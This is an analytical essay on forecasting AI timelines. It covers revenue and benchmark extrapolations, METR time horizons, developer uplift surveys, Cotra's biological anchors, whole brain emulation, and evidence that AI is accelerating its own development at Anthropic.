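Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, so it is harder to inflate than a test score. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

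Todd's figures show the growth rate rising from 3.2x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in the first months of 2026. At 3.2x a year, the same $20 billion would reach $100 trillion in 2033, and at 8x it would do so in early 2030. Part of the acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's own growth rate had risen. The 4.1x trend implied a little over $50 billion a year for all the leading companies by August 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $67 billion.

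A short burst of growth is a poor basis for a forecast. To show where naive extrapolation breaks down, the podcaster Rob Wiblin extended a few months of Anthropic's growth and found that its revenue would equal world GDP by early 2028, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* Even with a sound growth rate, the revenue threshold is a guess, because nobody knows how much a company would earn in the month it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue can also rise because the company gives customers a larger share of its chips.

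The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after models have answered nearly everything on some of the tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Because the index grows by a steady number of points each year, the number of years to a threshold is the remaining points divided by the yearly gain, with no logarithm.

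No one can say directly what score an Automated Coder would have, so forecasters convert the score into another measure, such as the 80% time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of that horizon. By this rule, if scores rise 14 points a year, horizons double every 4.3 months. If they rise 16.4 points a year, horizons double every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

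Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a proper scale. A degree Celsius is the same size at any temperature, but a rise from 150 to 151 on an index may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 161. The index can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the index is not evidence that AI is improving steadily. The line can still help with forecasting, but only if the conversion from points to the milestone holds at scores that no model has reached.

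### Three methods with similar dates

In the August update, Lifland and colleagues estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave nearly the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident.

The three estimates are less independent than they look. All three convert their metric into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms, and they share one projection of its growth. An error in that projection would shift all three dates in the same direction. Their data also largely reflect the success of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) at a few companies. Better coding agents score higher on METR's tasks, speed up programmers and increase subscription sales. Kokotajlo also chose the uncertain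 inputs for all three estimates. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but concede that they may have favoured values that fit what they already believed. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

However, the metrics can give different estimates of progress. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that at one stage the AI Futures Project's scoring put revenue at 80% of the path in the *AI 2027* scenario and uplift at only 17%. Part of that difference arose because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. A forecaster who relied on revenue alone would have thought the scenario much closer to schedule than one who relied on uplift.

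New evidence soon cast doubt on the August forecast, even though the three methods had agreed. In November METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI's help, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up development 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large at under 4%. Their new simple extrapolations, this time to a Superhuman AI Researcher, gave mid-2028 from self-reported uplift and dates in 2027 from the other metrics.

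### When tests run out and trends bend

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could estimate only that its horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours, Understanding AI reports. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," and METR later marked every measurement above 16 hours on the version 1.1 tasks as unreliable.

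Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone has to complete each one first to measure how long it takes. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Horizons at very high success rates are even harder to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length. If 2% of them were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

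Even a well-measured trend can change speed. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages, so a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but that fit describes only past growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, reported that growth had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold. It forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

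Some trends have sped up instead. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns problems that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected time horizons on such problems to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

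### Benchmarks and real work

A metric can also rise faster than the ability it stands for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish its researchers' real tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both final rates are below 50%, while the best models' horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week.

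METR's curve, fitted to the middle of each range, gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. In the same fit, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. These figures are rough because each curve rests on two data points and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and corrected for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also found an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and one of about 9 minutes at Google.

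Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay reaching a given threshold by only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the benchmark's growth rate is the wrong one to extend. OpenAI's numbers aren't enough to confirm this, because the company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the success rates suggest.

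Whether a model succeeds depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR's November tests included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This is a bigger problem for estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, because it must decide what is worth studying, than for estimating when an Automated Coder will.

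### Self-reported uplift and METR's trials

The uplift forecast depends on how much AI speeds programmers up, and programmers are poor judges of this. METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. The AI models of early 2025 slowed them down, although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up, by a measured 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks the true figure was higher. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Many also run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done.

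Surveys give much higher numbers. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speeds up to 12x in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR called these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. In Kokotajlo's model, a 12x uplift in October would mean the Automated Coder arrives in February 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that staff who reported 4x with Claude Mythos Preview were only about 1.6x as productive.

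The table applies the uplift formula to several of these figures, counting from mid-August 2026 with the threshold at 20x.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (Anthropic staff, spring survey) | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 1.6x (Greenblatt) | January 2028 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
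| 1.2x (top of METR's measured range) | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |

If staff have always exaggerated uplift minus one by the same factor, the surveys still give the right doubling time, and only the starting level needs correcting. Kokotajlo uses the surveys for this reason, since a bias would have to grow quickly to account for the rise. The bias might be growing, because people who use AI heavily take on work they would never have attempted without it, which makes it harder every month to compare with working alone. Repeated trials with similar programmers could test this, but METR's trials are getting harder to run as fewer programmers agree to work without AI.

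## Estimating from the resources the technology would need

Some forecasters work from the resources that go into a technology instead of its performance. They estimate how much of a resource the technology needs and how fast the amount people can afford is growing, then calculate when there will be enough. For AI, the main resource is computation, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). An engineer who knows which chips a company used, and for how long, can count the operations in a training run. This makes computation easier to measure than how much AI speeds up programmers, which programmers themselves can misjudge.

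### A requirement, a starting point and a growth rate

Suppose that training transformative AI takes 10^30 operations, that the largest training run so far used about 10^27, and that the largest run grows fourfold each year. Then, as with any steady trend:

years left = log(requirement / largest run) / log(yearly growth)

This is log(1,000) / log(4), or about five years, which gives the end of 2031. The growth rate is realistic, since the computation available for the largest runs grows 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The requirement is much less certain, so the table uses a range of values for it.

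| Requirement | Years left at 2x a year | At 4x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^30 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 10^33 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 10^36 | 30 | 15 | 9 |

If computation grows fourfold each year, a requirement 1,000 times larger moves the date from 2031 to 2036. If the requirement is 1,000 times smaller, or 10^27, there is already enough computation. Since transformative AI hasn't arrived, a forecaster who estimated 10^27 would have to conclude that the estimate was too low or that something other than computation is missing.

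Someone who thinks the requirement lies between 10^27 and 10^33, but doesn't know where, can give each of those six factors of ten the same probability. If computation grows fourfold each year, it covers 0.6 of a factor of ten annually, so each of the next ten years has a 10% chance of arrival. The median is the end of 2031, and the 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035. The hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if the technology hasn't arrived before then, rises from 10% in 2027 to 20% in 2032 because half of the possible requirements have been ruled out by then, whereas under Laplace's rule it would fall. If there is also a 30% chance that no amount of computation in this range is enough, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 drops from 50% to 35%.

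### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this calculation on a much larger scale in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*. Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so she based her guesses on the human brain and its evolution, and called them biological anchors.

She started with a central estimate of the brain's speed, 10^15 operations a second, uncertain by a factor of a hundred either way. She assumed that an AI doing the same work would need about ten times that speed.

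Cotra then estimated the computation needed to train such a system. A person reaches the age of 30 in about a billion seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while growing up. OpenAI had already used more than a tenth of that to train GPT-3. Cotra gave this estimate little weight because AI systems need far more examples than a child does. She gave most weight to estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain with the methods of 2020. To calculate these, she multiplied the network's operations per second by the number of training examples and the length of each example in seconds. The length matters because a system learning to plan a project may have to work for days before it finds out whether the plan was good.

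At 10^16 operations a second, 22 trillion examples of 32 seconds each require 7 × 10^30 operations. The table gives the same calculation for longer examples, along with the other anchors.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10^24 before corrections | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of one second to 17 minutes | 7 × 10^30 | 20% |
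| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 7 × 10^33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 7 × 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as much adjustable information as the human genome | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | above 10^40 | 10% |

The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

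The other half of the calculation is how much computation a developer could afford. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this would double every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result about as often. She also expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US economic output. By 2050, a dollar would buy 4,000 times as much computation, each operation would achieve 4,000 times as much, and a developer might spend $500 billion. Together, these would be equivalent to about 8 × 10^35 operations using 2020 algorithms.

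That is enough for anchors with 65% of the weight, if each is taken at its midpoint. But each anchor was a wide distribution, and part of it would still be out of reach in 2050. Astral Codex Ten reports the combined forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Her later revisions

Cotra's own median in 2020 was about 2050, close to the model's. In 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a median of about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The most important reason for the change was that she had first imagined a system able to do almost anything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting AI could automate the rest. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

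In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, according to a summary of her forecasts from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She also expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by then. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) was calling her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours within weeks.

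In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates when AI research will reach three milestones. She expects AI to be able to make some progress without humans within a couple of years. About two years after that, she expects that removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the people would, and within another year, that people would only hinder it. These milestones are narrower than the one in her 2020 report, so the gap between 2050 and the early 2030s does not entirely reflect a change of mind about the same event.

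### One bad input

The 2020 forecast was too late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. In fact, computation alone grew that fast, and better algorithms added a further factor of 3.0 a year instead of the 1.3 she assumed, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

Her middle requirement was about twelve factors of ten above GPT-3, so the formula from the small example shows how much this matters.

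| Yearly growth in effective compute from 2020 | Date when it has grown by 10^12 |
|---|---|
| 3.6x (Cotra's inputs) | 2042 |
| 4.7x (algorithms improve at the rate measured on image recognition) | 2038 |
| 8.3x (only the algorithm figure corrected) | 2033 |
| 10.7x (all inputs corrected) | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because growth in her model slowed once spending neared its limit. The analyst John Crox put the corrected figures into a 2023 version of Davidson's model, which also includes AI's contribution to AI research, and got 2030.

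Cotra took the algorithm figure mostly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark, but not on a transformative task that no system has yet done. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten describes later research in which algorithms improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

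The blogger Nostalgebraist complained in 2022 that such an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that the model used single values for the growth rates instead of distributions. In the table, changing the algorithm figure alone moves the date by nine years. If Cotra had spread her probability over that range, she would have given the early 2030s much more than a 10% chance.

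### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems differently, so an AI need not require about as much computation as a brain. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, much as aeroplanes were impossible to build in 1900 but possible in 1920. Earlier forecasts of this kind give his doubts some support. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's speed to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used much the same method and predicted the late 2020s.

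Defenders of the report reply that it uses the brain only to guess how large a network has to be, and doesn't assume AI will be built like one. It then uses experience with machine learning to estimate how much computation training the network would take. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, and those methods have kept improving with scale. But Yudkowsky was right that the report's forecast was too late. He had argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because people would find better ones in the meantime, and so far the first has happened.

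The comparison with the brain affects whether a 2022 discovery makes the estimated date later or earlier. Researchers at DeepMind found that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Cotra counted this as a reason for later dates, since a model the size of a brain would need more data than she had thought. In the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, some readers argued that a more efficient way to train AI should bring the date closer. Cotra is right if transformative AI has to be as large as a brain, but the readers are right if it only has to perform well enough, because a smaller model may then be sufficient.

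### Enough computation may not be enough

Moravec's first forecast failed for another reason. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's speed before 2010, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Cotra's method partly solves this problem because it includes the computation needed for training, which is the search for the program. It still assumes that developers can find suitable data and tasks, and the same amount of computation may produce very different results depending on how they use it. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* estimated that reinforcement learning is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of existing text. If so, a tenfold increase in computation may not bring as much progress as past tenfold increases did.

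Milestones in the physical world need more than computation. AI able to sustain itself without people, for example, would need to run mines, power plants and chip factories. A forecast based on training computation could therefore be right about when the software will arrive but decades too early for the milestone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says such AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years.

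The method's most obvious weakness is its estimate of the requirement, since Cotra's anchors differ by more than sixteen orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the median. That may keep the median stable, but the chance of very early or very late arrival still depends mostly on the extreme anchors. The reply also depends on fast growth. Once developers can no longer increase their spending, Cotra's assumptions about prices and algorithms leave growth of about 1.7x a year, and a thousandfold error in the requirement then shifts the arrival date by twelve years instead of three. The yearly chance of arrival should therefore be highest while spending is rising quickly.

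More recent models often use the same calculation without basing the resource requirement on the brain. Lifland and colleagues, for example, base the requirement for an Automated Coder on what AI systems have already done.

### Copying a brain in software

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building software that reproduces its internal processes closely enough to behave as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered progress towards this easier to measure than progress towards AI, because it has a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technology. Their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, divides the work into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result.

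Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would have to model how individual neurons fire, and perhaps the electrical and chemical processes inside them. That would require a scan at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres contains about 10^21 blocks of that size, so storing one byte for each would take about a billion terabytes.

Simulating a brain also takes a lot of computation. In 2006 a supercomputer took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 22 million neurons. Scaled up to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, the same method would need about 3 × 10^20 operations for each simulated second. This is roughly 300,000 times Cotra's estimate for the brain, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's mechanisms, while an AI only has to perform the same tasks.

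Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) turned the roadmap into a timeline by generating 100,000 scenarios with random dates for each input. In each scenario, emulation arrives only when the last input is ready, which makes the date later than a forecast for any single input would suggest. For example, if three independent inputs each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5%. Among the scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and only 2.4% had it before 2040.

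Computing power was the last input to arrive in 56% of those scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience arrived last in 51% and computing power in 32%. The median date moved only to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which computers never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. The model is therefore weak evidence about which input will arrive last.

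### The input furthest from ready

Scanning and computing have both improved since 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that mapping a neuron and its connections cost $16,500 in the first complete map, of a tiny worm, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. That cost would have to halve almost ten times to reach $10 billion. The cost per neuron has halved about every five years since the worm map appeared in 1986, and at that rate a human brain map would cost $10 billion in the 2070s. If AI that traces neurons in the images makes the cost halve every two years, it would reach $10 billion in the mid-2040s. Both dates may be too early, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated, and people still have to correct the AI's tracing.

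Researchers have run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. Memory and the speed of connections between chips now limit these simulations more than processing power does.

Interpretation is furthest from ready. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually leaves out much of the molecular detail that determines how they respond. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording an animal's brain activity before scanning its brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues found very few datasets that include both for the same animal. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers also don't know which biological details an emulation can safely leave out. They may still be able to copy a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, as Sandberg and Bostrom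 had hoped, but they need to know how its parts behave, and they can't yet learn that from scans.

This input has no price or growth rate to extrapolate. Sandberg called it the hardest to estimate because researchers can't tell which past projects it resembles until they have solved much of it. If it arrives last, emulation could come suddenly after decades of little visible progress. Computers may by then be cheap enough to run many copies. There should be years of warning if computing power arrives last instead, because emulations of smaller animals would already work.

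Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough to record and map in great detail. A faithful emulation of one of these animals would be better evidence of when human brain emulation might be possible than another fall in the price of scanning.

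## When AI speeds up its own development

Extending a steady trend works only if what drives it keeps growing at the same rate. Research drives progress in AI, and AI now does part of that research. A forecast that assumes constant growth gives a date that is too late if each improvement helps researchers find the next one sooner. The date may be too early if the next improvement is so much harder to find that the extra help can't make up for it.

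### The feedback loop

Improving AI software requires research labour and computing power for experiments. Researchers, whether people or AI, come up with ideas for better algorithms and write the code to test them. Running these tests on chips shows which ideas work. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and it then contributes more research labour.

A more capable AI adds more effort to AI research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so the next one takes more effort.

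Suppose AI does all of the research and needs 12 months to double its own ability. Each doubling makes research f times as fast and makes the next doubling take d times as much work. The second doubling then takes 12 × d/f months, the third takes 12 × (d/f)^2, and so on. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if f is greater than d, and more time if f is smaller.

| Gain in research speed per doubling (f) | Increase in work per doubling (d) | Months for each of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
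|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.41 | 1.5 | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 | 13 years |
| 2 | 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 113 years |

A forecaster who had seen only the first doubling and assumed constant growth would predict ten years in every row. Growth speeds up if f is greater than d, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if f is smaller. In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years. This couldn't happen in a real system, because algorithms can't become infinitely efficient, but the model doesn't show how far AI would get before reaching a limit.

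The third row differs from the first only because the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. If labour and computation matter equally, doubling the labour alone makes research only 1.41 times as fast (the square root of 2), and this smaller gain turns acceleration into a slow decline.

In practice, people still do much of the research, and companies keep adding staff and chips. Under these conditions, a weak loop speeds up progress without causing runaway growth. The loop's strength is the number of further doublings each doubling makes possible, which is log f / log d. If the strength is 0.5, ten doublings from added staff and chips make five more possible, those five make another 2.5 possible, and the total approaches 20. The loop multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1/(1 − strength), which is 1.25 for a strength of 0.2 and 2 for a strength of 0.5. The loop sustains itself only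 if its strength reaches 1, so AI could permanently double the pace of progress without causing an intelligence explosion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about AI speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for the 11 weeks to the end of October. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

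The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Lewis's objection to such indexes also applies here, because "twice as fast" assumes that a point gained in 2026 is worth as much as one gained in 2024.

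Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and no lasting change of pace. A single jump would bring every later date forward by the same few months, while a faster pace would bring distant dates forward by more than near ones.

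METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI is causing about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, so the loop in the table, where AI does everything, has not started. However, researchers described early signs that AI might soon make such contributions on its own.

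METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, chips or new algorithms, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including the reasons for the 80% guess. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's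 conclusions and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The 1.9 is a measurement worth taking seriously, though its range is wide. Forecasts that depend on the 80%, which is an expert guess, should allow for a much smaller share.

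### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimated this larger speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first split effective compute into algorithms and training computation, which was still growing at about its old rate. If each normally supplies half of all progress, doubling the total raises it from 1 to 2. Computation still supplies 0.5, so algorithms have to supply 1.5 instead of 0.5, a threefold increase. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

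The next assumption concerns how researchers find better algorithms. Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula from economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. She gave research labour and experiment computation equal weight:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment computation^0.5

If AI has not increased the computation available for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of the required speed-up. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

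Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, growth in staff and chips roughly made up for this. When progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the number of human researchers still grows at the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. For this reason, Cotra raised her estimate to about tenfold, without a precise calculation, and called it very uncertain.

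The result depends heavily on the second step. The table gives the labour needed before any allowance for harder ideas.

| Assumption about experiments | Algorithms improve 2x as fast | 2.5x as fast | 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour has one-third of the weight | 8x | 16x | 27x |
| Labour has half of the weight (Cotra) | 4x | 6x | 9x |
| Labour has 55% of the weight | 3.5x | 5x | 7x |
| Experiment computation grows in step with labour | 2x | 2.5x | 3x |

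The economist's case for the last row is that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) makes this argument and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is under 50%. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's version of the formula, which gives labour 55% of the weight. If labour and experiment computation have grown by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

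One could also count the extra chips as part of AI's contribution, since they became worth buying only because AI made researchers more productive. The loop would then depend on the company's budget and on chip factories, which can't expand as quickly as software, and the speed-up would weaken if the supply of chips fell behind.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people have to divide up the work and coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar test for a fourfold speed-up, which is that the company would be equally happy to have no AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, Redwood thought it very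 unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up.

The direct evidence is mixed. The 12x from October's staff polls is close to Cotra's figure but weak evidence. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line of code is as useful as before, the eightfold increase still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, although some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) thought that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold.

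These lower figures all predate the models that Anthropic's staff used in October, so researchers may have become several times faster in half a year. Alternatively, one of Cotra's assumptions may be wrong. If the tenfold figure is right and the gains keep compounding, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

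### Dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment, which was their most important evidence. If AI causes 80% of an acceleration of 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They use this figure, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

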